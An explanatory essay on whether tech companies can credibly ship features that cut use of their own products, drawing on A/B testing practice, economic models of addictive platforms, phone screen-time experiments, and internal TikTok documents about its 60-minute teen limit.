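# Can a company credibly ship features that work against its own engagement metrics?

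## Why a promise to reduce use of one's own product is hard to believe

A self-limiting feature is a part of a product whose stated purpose is to limit use of the product. Examples include daily time limits on phones, pop-ups on social networks that suggest a break, and deposit caps on betting sites. Chatbot providers offer similar features. Most of these companies earn more when people use their products more, through advertising, wagers, or subscriptions that frequent users are less likely to cancel. Such a company stands to lose money if its self-limiting feature works, which gives outsiders an obvious reason to doubt it.

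How strongly a feature limits use depends on who can lift the limit and how quickly. A soft limit can be dismissed at once by the user, with a tap or a passcode they already know, as with TikTok's one-hour daily limit for teenagers. A hard limit is one the user cannot lift immediately. The default setting also matters, since many people never open the settings menu.

Chatbot providers can show restraint in ways other than time limits. They can reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They can tone down companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They can also tone down an ordinary chatbot's relational persona, a manner that is warm, empathetic and engaging rather than brief and task-oriented. Providers usually say they make these changes to give better advice or keep users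 safer, with less chat as a side effect. But because the changes can still reduce use, promises to make them are hard to believe for the same reason as promises to add a timer.

Calling such a feature credible can mean four different things: that it reduces use (effect), that the company meant it to (intent), that it will stay in place at the same strength once it starts to cost money or public attention moves on (durability), or that someone outside the company can check its claims (verifiability). A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a regulator can force an unwilling company to install a limit that works, and sincere designers can build one that nobody switches on.

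### How engagement metrics decide what ships

Companies use engagement metrics to track how much people use their products. The common ones are time spent (minutes of use per person per day), daily active users (the number of different people who use the product on a given day) and retention (the share of users still using it after a set period, such as a month).

Large internet companies use these numbers to choose between versions of a product. They do this with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions and compare how those users behave. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how this worked at Microsoft. A team chose a metric, called the "Overall Evaluation Criterion", and went ahead with an idea if it improved that metric. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to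 improve.

A self-limiting feature tested by that procedure, with time spent as the criterion, fails if it succeeds in reducing use. A former Meta data scientist described something similar in court in August 2026, testifying that the company had declined to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its core metrics, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

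The people who run these tests know that a metric can improve while the product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that showed some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked good by comparison. If Microsoft had used either number as its goal, it would have made the search engine worse on purpose. The team concluded that it should aim for more sessions per user, on the theory that satisfied people come back, and for fewer searches per session as long as users finish what they came to do. *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a criterion for Bing that weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user.

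Engagement can be measured in several ways, and a feature can raise one measure while lowering another. Sessions per user is one such measure, so a company that judges its products by return visits has less reason to worry about a break reminder than one that judges them by minutes of use.

The other difficulty is that most tests are short, while people may take months to change their habits. To measure slow effects, companies keep a holdout group, a random set of users who go without a feature (or a whole batch of features) for a long time. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* gives the example of Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests every day and keeps one group out of all of them to measure the changes' combined effect.

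### Why a long session is ambiguous

In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He had earlier told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. The plaintiff's lawyer showed him internal documents that "seemed to contradict that statement" (Education Week, 2026), including "milestones" that had daily use per person rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that the company had dropped such goals at some point, and that people do more of what is useful to them. When the lawyer asked whether doing something more might also reflect addiction, Zuckerberg agreed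 that it could, but he didn't think this was such a case.

Time spent on a product doesn't by itself show whether people want to use it that much, because some have self-control problems, meaning they use it more than they planned to or would choose in advance. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimate that such problems account for about 31% of social media use. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the host would see the same eating if the guest were hoping for the bowl to be put somewhere else.

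Their model makes this exact. A user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two decision-makers inside: an impulsive one that grabs the next item without thinking, and a forward-looking one whose preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item the impulsive self takes over with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The forward-looking self stays interested after each item with probability *q*. While interested, it gets an average value *v* from an item, and an item's worth of time spent elsewhere would have brought it *W*. If the user visits at all, then on average:

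- session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the overrun, when the user has had enough but keeps scrolling.

If *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5, *q* is 0.9 and there is no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items and gets a benefit of 5. Suppose the company then changes its feed and the average session grows to 14 items. If the new content holds the user's real interest for longer, the benefit rises to 7. If the company has instead raised moreishness to 0.8, the benefit drops to 1. The company logs 14 items either way. When moreishness reaches about 0.83, the session grows to 15 items and the benefit falls to zero; past that point, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can adjust,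 the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

They assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the failure comes from treating what users do as what they prefer. They also note that this failure isn't universal. For some content, more like salad than chips, the longest sessions are the best ones.

The same ambiguity applies in reverse to a self-limiting feature. Suppose a break reminder brings the 14-item session back down to 10. In the moreish case the user gains 4 units of benefit, and in the other case loses 2. A measured fall in minutes shows that the feature reduced use, but not whether anyone is better off. To learn that, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what people say they wanted beforehand or what they will pay for a limit.

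### What competition does to restraint

A company might see all this and still feel unable to act on it. In the model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), each platform chooses how "addictive" to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once people have joined, each additional minute on it is more valuable to them. Users see these choices, then decide which platforms to join and how to divide their time among them. Platforms earn more when users spend more time on them.

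The effect of competition on addictiveness depends on whether users have time to spare. If their time is already full, a monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness and sets it at zero, while two rivals both raise it to take minutes from each other. If users have plenty of time left, monopoly is worse, because the monopolist raises addictiveness until users are on the verge of leaving, whereas a competitor would give them somewhere else to go.

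A model of competing platforms predicts that a platform that restrains itself alone will lose users' time to its rivals. When addictive design is costly enough to develop, all the platforms would make more profit under a common cap, so restraint is more believable from a whole industry, or when the law requires it, than from one firm. A curfew on all users can lead platforms to make their products less addictive, but one person's own curfew doesn't affect design, and in the model nobody adopts one.

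How a company earns revenue matters too. In their model, Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms choose zero addictiveness when they charge a price unrelated to time spent, and they suggest that charging "may work as a commitment to less addictive features". Users aren't always better off, though, because the price offsets some of the gain. When total time is fixed, competing free services can leave them better off than competing paid ones. The result may be only partly encouraging for chatbots sold by subscription, because users in the model pay once. Monthly subscribers decide again every month, so a company that believes heavy users renew more often still has a reason to care about use. The model also assumes that people can see how addictive a service is before they join and know their own weakness. If they underestimate that weakness, the risk that they will stay away doesn't restrain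 the company.

### When less use pays for itself

Whether a self-limiting feature is a sacrifice for the company depends on retention. If 10% of users leave each month, the average user stays 10 months (1 divided by the monthly loss rate). If a feature cuts each user's monthly minutes by 5% but users then stay longer, the company may get those minutes back.

| Monthly retention with the feature | Average stay | Change in lifetime minutes per user |
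|---|---|---|
| 90% (no improvement) | 10 months | −5% |
| 90.3% | 10.3 months | −2% |
| 90.5% | 10.5 months | 0 |
| 91% | 11.1 months | +5.6% |

To break even, a company must reduce its monthly rate of customer loss by the same proportion as it reduces minutes of use, which here means from 10% to 9.5%. The 90% monthly retention rate is assumed for this example. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* found that over 89% of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after a full quarter. That is roughly 96% a month, and at that rate the company would need to raise retention by only 0.2 percentage points. A company that needs results soon would need a larger gain, because it loses the minutes now and regains them later.

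There is decent evidence from advertising that short tests misjudge the long-run effects of restraint, which in this case means showing fewer ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes experiments at Google on how people learn to ignore bad ads. The findings led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages, and the researchers concluded that such cuts can be neutral or even good for business in the long run. At the music service Pandora, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, kept almost 35 million listeners on fixed levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a short test would have suggested.

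A company can detect even a half-percentage-point change in monthly retention. Doing so by the usual statistical standards takes about 55,000 users in each arm of a test, a trivial number for a large platform. Outsiders can't run the test because they can't assign people to different versions of the product.

### Statements, signals and commitments

A company can say "We care about your wellbeing" just as easily when it is false as when it is true, so observers learn little from the statement. They can learn more from a costly signal, which is an action that would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said.

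A feature that gives better evidence of a company's good intent tends to be less likely to last. In the table, the feature that lifts retention to 91% makes money, so any profit-seeking company would ship it. Shipping it doesn't show whether the company cares about users, but the feature will probably last because keeping it is in the company's interest. The feature that lifts retention only to 90.3% loses money. A company that knows this and ships it anyway gives better evidence of good intent, but its next chief executive will have a reason to remove the feature.

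A company can make such a promise credible by taking a step that makes it hard or impossible to break later, such as signing a contract with penalties, supporting a binding law, or adopting a revenue model that doesn't reward time spent on the product. Users have a smaller version of the same problem when they make promises to themselves, which is why a hard limit can help someone whom a soft limit doesn't. But only the company knows its retention figure, so outsiders can't tell a real sacrifice from a profitable tweak, and even a sincere sacrifice is a poor signal.

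### Why companies might do it anyway

Economists encountered this puzzle earlier with polluters. Lyon wrote in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection seems strange, "if not downright suspicious", and noted several competing explanations. Self-limiting features have at least six possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Long-run retention is the most straightforward motive for restraining use. Users who burn out leave, so a company may prefer to slow them down. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), a paper mainly about reducing addiction, notes that platforms could use the same methods to spot fatigue and "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout". A company with this motive will restrain use only up to the break-even point.

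Reputation with parents, advertisers or employees is another. It rewards features that people notice, which needn't be the ones that work.

A company may also limit use of its product to head off regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), political campaigning is costly for consumers, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The paper's data on toxic chemicals fit this model. Firms cut their releases where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, grew, so self-interest produced a real benefit. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If this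 motive dominates, companies should release features that reduce use when bills are proposed, and those features should be weaker than what the bills would require.

Defence in court has become a more pressing reason to ship such features. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). YouTube's lawyer had told the jurors that users could turn off the features at issue, and that "the only tool that works is the one you use" (Claims Journal, 2026). When four states took Meta to trial in August, its lawyers again sought to show that the company had tried to address overuse, and Instagram's break reminder came up in testimony (Michigan Public, 2026). *The Meta social media trial* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports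 that California's lawyer put the possible penalties at $193 billion and Meta put them at $1.4 trillion. With penalties this large possible, a feature is useful as evidence even if hardly anyone uses it. A company with this motive needs a feature that is easy to describe to a jury much more than it needs one that has a large effect.

Saving money on computing is a motive to reduce use mainly for chatbot providers. An extra minute of scrolling costs a social network very little, but a chatbot provider pays for the computation behind every reply. A subscriber on a flat fee who talks for six hours a day may cost more than they bring in. The provider could therefore save money by shortening the longest sessions, but it would have no similar reason to discourage short, frequent visits.

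Finally, a feature may hurt a rival's product more than the company's own. This is most plausible where one firm controls the device and others supply the apps people use on it. A phone maker is paid when it sells the phone, and when its timer closes a social media app for the evening, most of the lost advertising revenue would have gone to the app's owner.

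## Screen-time limits on phones

In 2018, Apple added a tool for limiting phone use called Screen Time, and Google added one called Digital Wellbeing to Android phones. Both show people how long they spend in their apps and let them set daily limits. An iPhone user who reaches a limit can ignore it for one minute, 15 minutes or the rest of the day, as Vu and Tagliabue explain in *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025).

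Apple also has a stricter setting, "Block at End of Limit". On iPhones running iOS 26, it appears only once the user has set a passcode, according to iDownloadBlog's *Fix Screen Time App Limits not working at all in iOS 26*. Parents can use it to enforce a limit as long as their child doesn't learn the passcode, but adults who set their own passcode can lift the limit whenever they like.

The most detailed evidence on whether limits work for adults comes from a tool that was harder to get around.

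### An experiment with stricter limits

In spring 2020, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media. *Digital Addiction* (2021) reports results for the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. All of them installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the study, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on six categories that people find especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the treatments began, participants spent 333 minutes a day on their phones, 153 of them on these six.

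The experiment ran in three-week periods and had two treatments. The researchers assigned each treatment independently and at random, so some people got both and some got neither.

The first treatment offered a quarter of participants a temporary payment of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six categories, up to $150. Over the 20 days that counted, this came to $2.50 per hour of reduced use. Participants learned about the payment three weeks before it started.

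The second treatment, given to 60% of participants, was a limit tool inside Phone Dashboard. People could set a daily limit for any app, and changes took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. The researchers randomly assigned users to five groups. Four could get more time after a wait of zero, two, five or 20 minutes, and the fifth could not get more time. Setting a limit was optional and earned no reward, but the researchers used surveys to walk people through the steps and encourage them to choose limits that matched the use they considered ideal.

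The payment cut use of the six categories by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People who had received it still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app less now makes a person want it less later.

The limit tool cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and was still cutting it by 19 minutes a day in the final week. About 89% of people with the tool at some point set a limit tight enough to restrict their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last period. On average they said they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone who always used their phone as planned would have no reason to do.

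The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people asked for extensions. About half of the time they saved, roughly 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes out of 333, or 3%. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps.

Both treatments reduced signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than intended. Effects on well-being were small. The payment raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's scores vary), mostly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. The limit tool's effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The surveys covered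 at most six weeks of reduced use, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a year of reduced use.

### How the model gets to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of app use comes from self-control problems. The experiment didn't measure this share directly, so they calculated it by putting the results into a model that includes temptation and habit. Temptation makes an hour on the apps seem more valuable in the moment than it seemed in advance. Habit means that using the apps in one period increases the desire to use them in the next.

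The calculation has four steps:

1. **Price.** A payment of $2.50 per hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day. Each dollar per hour is therefore worth about 22 minutes of daily use.
2. **Temptation.** In its first three weeks, the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of $1.09 per hour would have had the same effect, so the model puts the strength of temptation at $1.09 per hour.
3. **Habit.** Of the 55.9 minutes that people cut while they were being paid, 19.2 persisted into the next period and 12.3 into the one after. According to the model, this means that an extra minute of use adds 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49.
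4. **Long run.** People who permanently lose the 24.3 tempted minutes also lose the habit that those minutes fed. That removes another 0.49 minutes for each minute lost, then 0.49 for each of those, and so on.

The long-run effect is then:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31%.

About half of this figure was observed in the experiment, and habit accounts for the rest. Without step 4, the same data give 24 minutes, or 16% of use. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether habits respond to a limit as they do to a payment. The data don't fit the model well on this point, because the limit tool's effect should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the tool, or that habits may work differently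 with limits than with prices.

The model also assumes that the limit tool removes all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low because users could often get more time. If the tool removed only part of it, temptation must be stronger than $1.09 per hour. Most of the paper's 19 alternative estimates are higher than the main one.

The simplest version of the model also assumes that people ignore habit when they decide how much to use an app. The experiment supports this fairly well. Participants correctly predicted that the payment's effect would outlast it, yet they barely cut back in the weeks before it began, even though cutting back early would have made the money easier to earn. They cut back about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who plan ahead.

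Other assumptions are harder to check. The model assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect on use, and it leaves out the way one person's social media use draws in others. The participants also chose to join the study, and they did so during the first months of the pandemic. Weighting the sample to look more like the US population raises the estimate, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

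In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June 2026, the same economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026) still put the share at about a third, but they emphasize how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and that they can't draw direct conclusions about people under 18 from their data. They also expect that a tool offered without the guided set-up would have had a smaller effect.

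The brief puts the cost of this overuse at about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its US users, beyond what they pay. People can use a platform more than they'd like and still be better off having it.

### What the built-in tools do

Apple's and Google's limits should be weaker than the ones in the experiment because people have to find them first and can usually override them immediately. Allcott and colleagues write that people rarely use such tools, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. When the economists recruited their sample in 2020, only 5% of people said they already used an app to limit their phone use.

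Trials of the built-in tools are small. Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, followed 112 people over several weeks. One group set time limits, a second switched their screens to greyscale, and a third only tracked their use. Time limits reduced use gradually, and by less than greyscale did. Reducing use had no immediate effect on well-being or academic performance.

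Vu and Tagliabue repeated part of this study with young adult iPhone users, asking some to set app limits and use Downtime, which blocks most apps during chosen hours. After a week, the eight people with limits averaged 328 minutes a day, while the nine who only tracked their use averaged 299. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a trial with 17 people could have missed even a fairly large benefit, so it's weak evidence that the limits fail. People with limits did report that their phones kept them up less often.

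A limit can also backfire. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, by the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, describes ten experiments by Jackie Silverman, Shalena Srna and Jordan Etkin. In most of them, participants had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull task that paid. Some set a reminder to appear after a certain amount of time on the fun activity. In nearly every experiment, the reminder failed to reduce that time, and it often increased it. The researchers' explanation is that once people have budgeted four minutes for Pinterest, they feel free to use all four.

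Very low limits were the exception. People who chose the lowest option spent less time on the fun activity, and a field test of TikTok's own time limit found the same. This may help explain why the tool in the 2020 experiment worked, since its users had just been asked how much they would ideally use each app and set limits well below their current use. A few minutes in a laboratory are weak evidence of how people behave over an evening at home, but the experiments suggest that recommending a generous limit could do more harm than having no limit.

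User surveys may not show whether limits work. In one experiment where limits increased the time spent, 51% of participants believed that their limit had reduced it, and only 8% noticed the increase. A phone maker could truthfully report that most users find its limits helpful even if the limits don't reduce screen time.

### Usage dashboards and grey screens

Dashboards that show people how much they use their phones seem to do little by themselves. In Zimmermann and Sobolev's trial, people who only tracked their use didn't reduce it, according to Vu and Tagliabue. In the larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the control group could also see its daily and weekly totals in Phone Dashboard, so the 22-minute reduction was in addition to any effect of the dashboard.

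Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem. The researchers told participants their recent average use, then offered them a reward for accurately predicting their future use. The control group underestimated its use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Most people knew roughly how much they would use the apps, including many who wished they would use them less.

Greyscale has better evidence behind it. Removing color from the screen makes apps less attractive without blocking them. In Zimmermann and Sobolev's trial, it reduced use immediately. *A cross-over feasibility trial of smartphone grayscale mode in medical students* also found a modest but consistent reduction, though it describes the result as preliminary. Some of those students shifted their activity elsewhere, and some needed color for navigation or coursework. Greyscale is as easy to turn off as a soft time limit,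 but it works throughout the day, while a time limit takes effect only when the user most wants to continue.

These tools probably won't do much for people who don't want to cut down. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies in which researchers asked young adults to limit social media to 30 minutes a day. Most didn't follow through, and those who did reported no greater improvement in well-being than people who carried on as usual. In the 2020 experiment, the limit tool and the payment improved survey outcomes two to three times as much for people who had wanted to restrict their use as for people who hadn't.

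### Comparing hard and soft limits

The obvious way to make a limit more effective is to make it harder to dismiss. *GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019) compared three versions of an app that limited total phone use. In every version, users set their own daily limit. The 36 participants tried all three versions over four weeks, which included an initial period without limits.

The first version only displayed warnings once the limit had passed. The second locked the phone for a short time, then allowed 15 minutes of use before locking it again for longer. The third locked it until midnight.

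| Version | Weekday reduction per day | Frustration (0–100) | Share who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 32 minutes (not statistically significant) | 36 | 14% |
| Temporary lock | 50 minutes | 42 | 53% |
| Lock until midnight | 74 minutes | 52 | 33% |

When the warning appeared, 92% of participants tapped the button to continue. The full lock clearly reduced weekday use more than the warning did. The temporary lock's effect was between the two, but with so few participants, the difference between it and the warning could be due to chance. At weekends all three versions reduced use by similar amounts.

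Users also adapted to the stricter versions. Half of the participants said that the threat of a lock affected the limit they chose, and some allowed themselves more time to be safe. The app let users raise their limit, and 20 of the 36 did so at some point while using the full lock. One participant had to drive home from a shopping mall without a navigation app because the phone had locked. Experiences like this may lead people to abandon a strict tool.

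A short delay before granting more time might avoid much of this problem. If temptation fades within a few minutes, people who have to wait will decide more calmly, and they can still open a map when they need one. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned waits in 2020, and the results should show how long the delay needs to be. They are analyzing those results with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, and for now they call the right amount of friction an open question.

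### Why phone makers offer limits

A phone's timer hurts mainly the companies whose apps it closes. Apple can lose a little revenue too, because it takes a commission on many in-app purchases and Google pays it a share of the revenue from searches in Safari. But an hour of scrolling through another company's feed is worth little to Apple, and a user who closes one app often opens another on the same phone.

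Google has more to lose because it sells advertising on YouTube and across the web. In the 2020 experiment, the limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, including 18 minutes on YouTube and web browsers. A limit on an Android phone can therefore cost Google money, though participants most wanted to restrict Facebook.

These tools cost phone makers little, so offering them is weak evidence that the companies are willing to put users' interests ahead of profit. For the same reason, the companies face little financial pressure to remove the tools, and both still offer them eight years after launch.

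Even if strict limits would cost them little, phone makers may keep limits easy to dismiss because people blame the phone when it locks them out. A phone maker gains little when a customer spends less time on Facebook, but it may lose the next sale if that customer can't open a train ticket. This is a good reason not to impose hard limits on everyone, but a weaker argument against offering a two-minute delay to adults who ask for one.

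In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Apple had also removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps over the previous year, after launching its own tool. Some developers accused Apple of pushing out competitors. Apple replied that it was concerned about security. The apps used mobile device management, a technology designed to let employers control their staff's phones, which could give an app's developer access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history.

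The privacy risk was real, but Apple had approved many of these apps in the past, and in June 2019 it changed its rules to let parental-control apps use the technology under certain conditions. This suggests that it could have protected users' privacy without removing the apps. The episode shows that a company can offer a feature for limiting phone use while making it harder for customers to get a stronger one from someone else, though it doesn't show that Apple wanted people to use their phones more.

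Apple's control over the iPhone also limited what researchers could test. Allcott and colleagues studied only Android users because outside developers couldn't build a comparable limit tool for iPhones at the time. Apple opened parts of Screen Time to outside developers in 2021, and the market has since grown to include apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen, which make people pause before opening other apps.

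## Time limits for teenagers on TikTok and Instagram

A social network that limits its users' time gives up advertising sales, unlike a phone maker. The Hawaii Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) against TikTok quotes the company's own statement that an advertising-based business model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app".

TikTok and Instagram both have default time limits or reminders for teenagers. Lawsuits have revealed internal documents about both, so outsiders know more about how these features worked and why the companies built them than they do about most self-limiting features.

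### TikTok's 60-minute default

In March 2023, TikTok announced that every account belonging to someone under 18 would get a daily limit of 60 minutes. To keep watching after that, teenagers have to enter a passcode. Keenan (2023), TikTok's head of trust and safety, described this as making "an active decision to extend that time" in *New features for teens and families on TikTok*.

Teenagers can switch the limit off. If they do and then spend more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day, the app prompts them to set their own limit. TikTok had tried a similar prompt the year before and reported that it increased use of its screen-time tools by 234%. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell how many more people used the tools, since a rise from 1% of users to 3.3% would be an increase of about that size.

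The rule for children under 13 is stricter. After 60 minutes, a parent or guardian has to enter a passcode to allow only 30 more minutes, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok sets a new default screen-time limit for teen users* (2023). Children can't extend the limit themselves, but this applies only to those who give their real age. Linda Charmaraman, a researcher at the Wellesley Centers for Women, told the broadcaster that the new limits looked like a good-faith effort. At the time, outsiders had little evidence beyond the announcement.

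### What TikTok's own tests found

In October 2024, 14 attorneys general sued TikTok after investigating it for more than two years. The Kentucky attorney general's office blacked out the parts of its complaint that quoted TikTok's internal documents but revealed them by mistake, and reporters read them before a judge sealed the complaint.

Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reported that in TikTok's A/B test of the default limit, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. Kentucky alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. According to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky's complaint also said that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only on the condition that its effect on the company's "core metrics" be minimal.

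The documents also contain evidence about the limit's purpose. Michigan Public quoted a project manager as saying the real goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and adding, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) attributes these remarks to two different documents. The first comes from a January 2023 presentation, which listed public trust as the first of three measures of success for the 60-minute limit. The second comes from a product manager's comment on a summary of TikTok's screen-time tools in general. The manager went on to say that the actual goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention, the latter being the motive described earlier.

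Litigants chose these excerpts because they help their case. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and that the company had introduced its default limits voluntarily and stood by them. He has a point about the quotations. Massachusetts names only one of the three measures of success, and the other two might make the presentation look better. Companies also routinely cap the losses they will accept from a new feature, so the 10% threshold isn't damning by itself. The test result is harder to dismiss, because it's a measurement and Haurek's statement didn't dispute it.

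According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' complaint, TikTok knew that roughly 40% of teenagers spent more than two hours a day on the app. If a 60-minute limit had held, each of them would have spent at least an hour less on it each day, and the average across all teenagers would have fallen by at least 24 minutes, or about 22% of the 108.5-minute average. This is a rough calculation, since the 40% and the 108.5 minutes may describe slightly different groups. But it suggests that a limit that held would have cut use by more than twice the amount that would have sent the feature back for redesign. Even the optional tool in the 2020 experiment on adults, which cut use of tempting apps by 16%, would have exceeded that threshold.

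The clearest sign of intent in the documents concerns a different feature, a button TikTok was planning in 2022 that would reset a user's feed. The button was partly a response to critics who said the feed trapped people in streams of harmful videos. According to Massachusetts, a product director worried about the effect on the business, and employees had to work out how to offer the button with "limited adoption 'by design'" while still being able to "credibly claim externally" that TikTok was dealing with the problem. Context might soften those phrases, but it's hard to think of a context that would make them innocent.

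### Why the limit changed so little

TikTok gave every teenager the same passcode, 1234, and printed it on the time-limit prompt above a large red button marked "Return to TikTok". The company had considered having users create their own codes, but decided that this would turn the prompt into a "memory test" and add too much "friction".

The prompt also appeared only once a day. Someone who watched for three hours saw it after the first hour and could then keep watching without interruption. The feed stayed the same, so the next video was as well matched to the viewer as the last. In the earlier model of impulsive and forward-looking selves, the limit gave the forward-looking self one chance a day to stop but did nothing to reduce moreishness.

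Some teenagers never reached 60 minutes, so the effect on those who saw the prompt must have been larger than the average, but it still can't have been large. If only half of the teenagers reached the limit, that half would have cut back by about three minutes each.

TikTok's users had told its researchers that more complex passcodes, and a wait between entering the code and being able to watch again, would work better. TikTok considered a mandatory 15-minute break but rejected it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts also alleges that the chief executive, Shou Chew, blocked a proposal for a non-personalized feed because of its "negative business impact", although company research indicated that such a feed could reduce compulsive use among minors.

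The milder tools that TikTok did release had little effect. TikTok decided to accept a drop of at most 5% in minors' time on the app from a dashboard showing people how long they had spent there, then found that the dashboard didn't affect their use at all. Weekly summaries didn't reduce use by a statistically significant amount among the people who signed up for them. TikTok also inserts videos into the feed that suggest taking a break. A public policy director wrote that these videos made "a good talking point" with policymakers but were "not altogether effective". Chew later cited them in public as evidence that TikTok doesn't want people to stay as long as possible.

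ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has built stronger limits into Douyin, its Chinese app. Douyin limits some minors to 40 minutes a day and is unavailable to them at certain hours. It can also insert a five-second pause between videos for people who have been watching too long. According to TikTok's internal documents, these restrictions helped teenagers and heavy users control extreme use. ByteDance adopted them under heavy pressure from the Chinese authorities, so they don't show that it would choose to restrict use without that pressure.

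### Night-time prompts and parents' passcodes

TikTok has also added prompts tied to the time of day. The 2023 announcement included a reminder that users could set for their own bedtime. In March 2025, TikTok added a full-screen message with calming music that interrupts the feed of under-16s after 10 pm, followed by a second message, harder to dismiss, for those who keep watching. These prompts are better targeted than the daily limit, because an hour of videos at midnight is worse for a teenager than an hour after school, but teenagers can still dismiss them.

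Cutting off notifications, by contrast, doesn't depend on the teenager's willpower. According to Keenan, TikTok stops sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds at 9 pm and to 16- and 17-year-olds at 10 pm. Massachusetts alleges that the company took almost a year and a half to introduce muting at night, even though someone there had called it "an obvious low effort, high impact investment".

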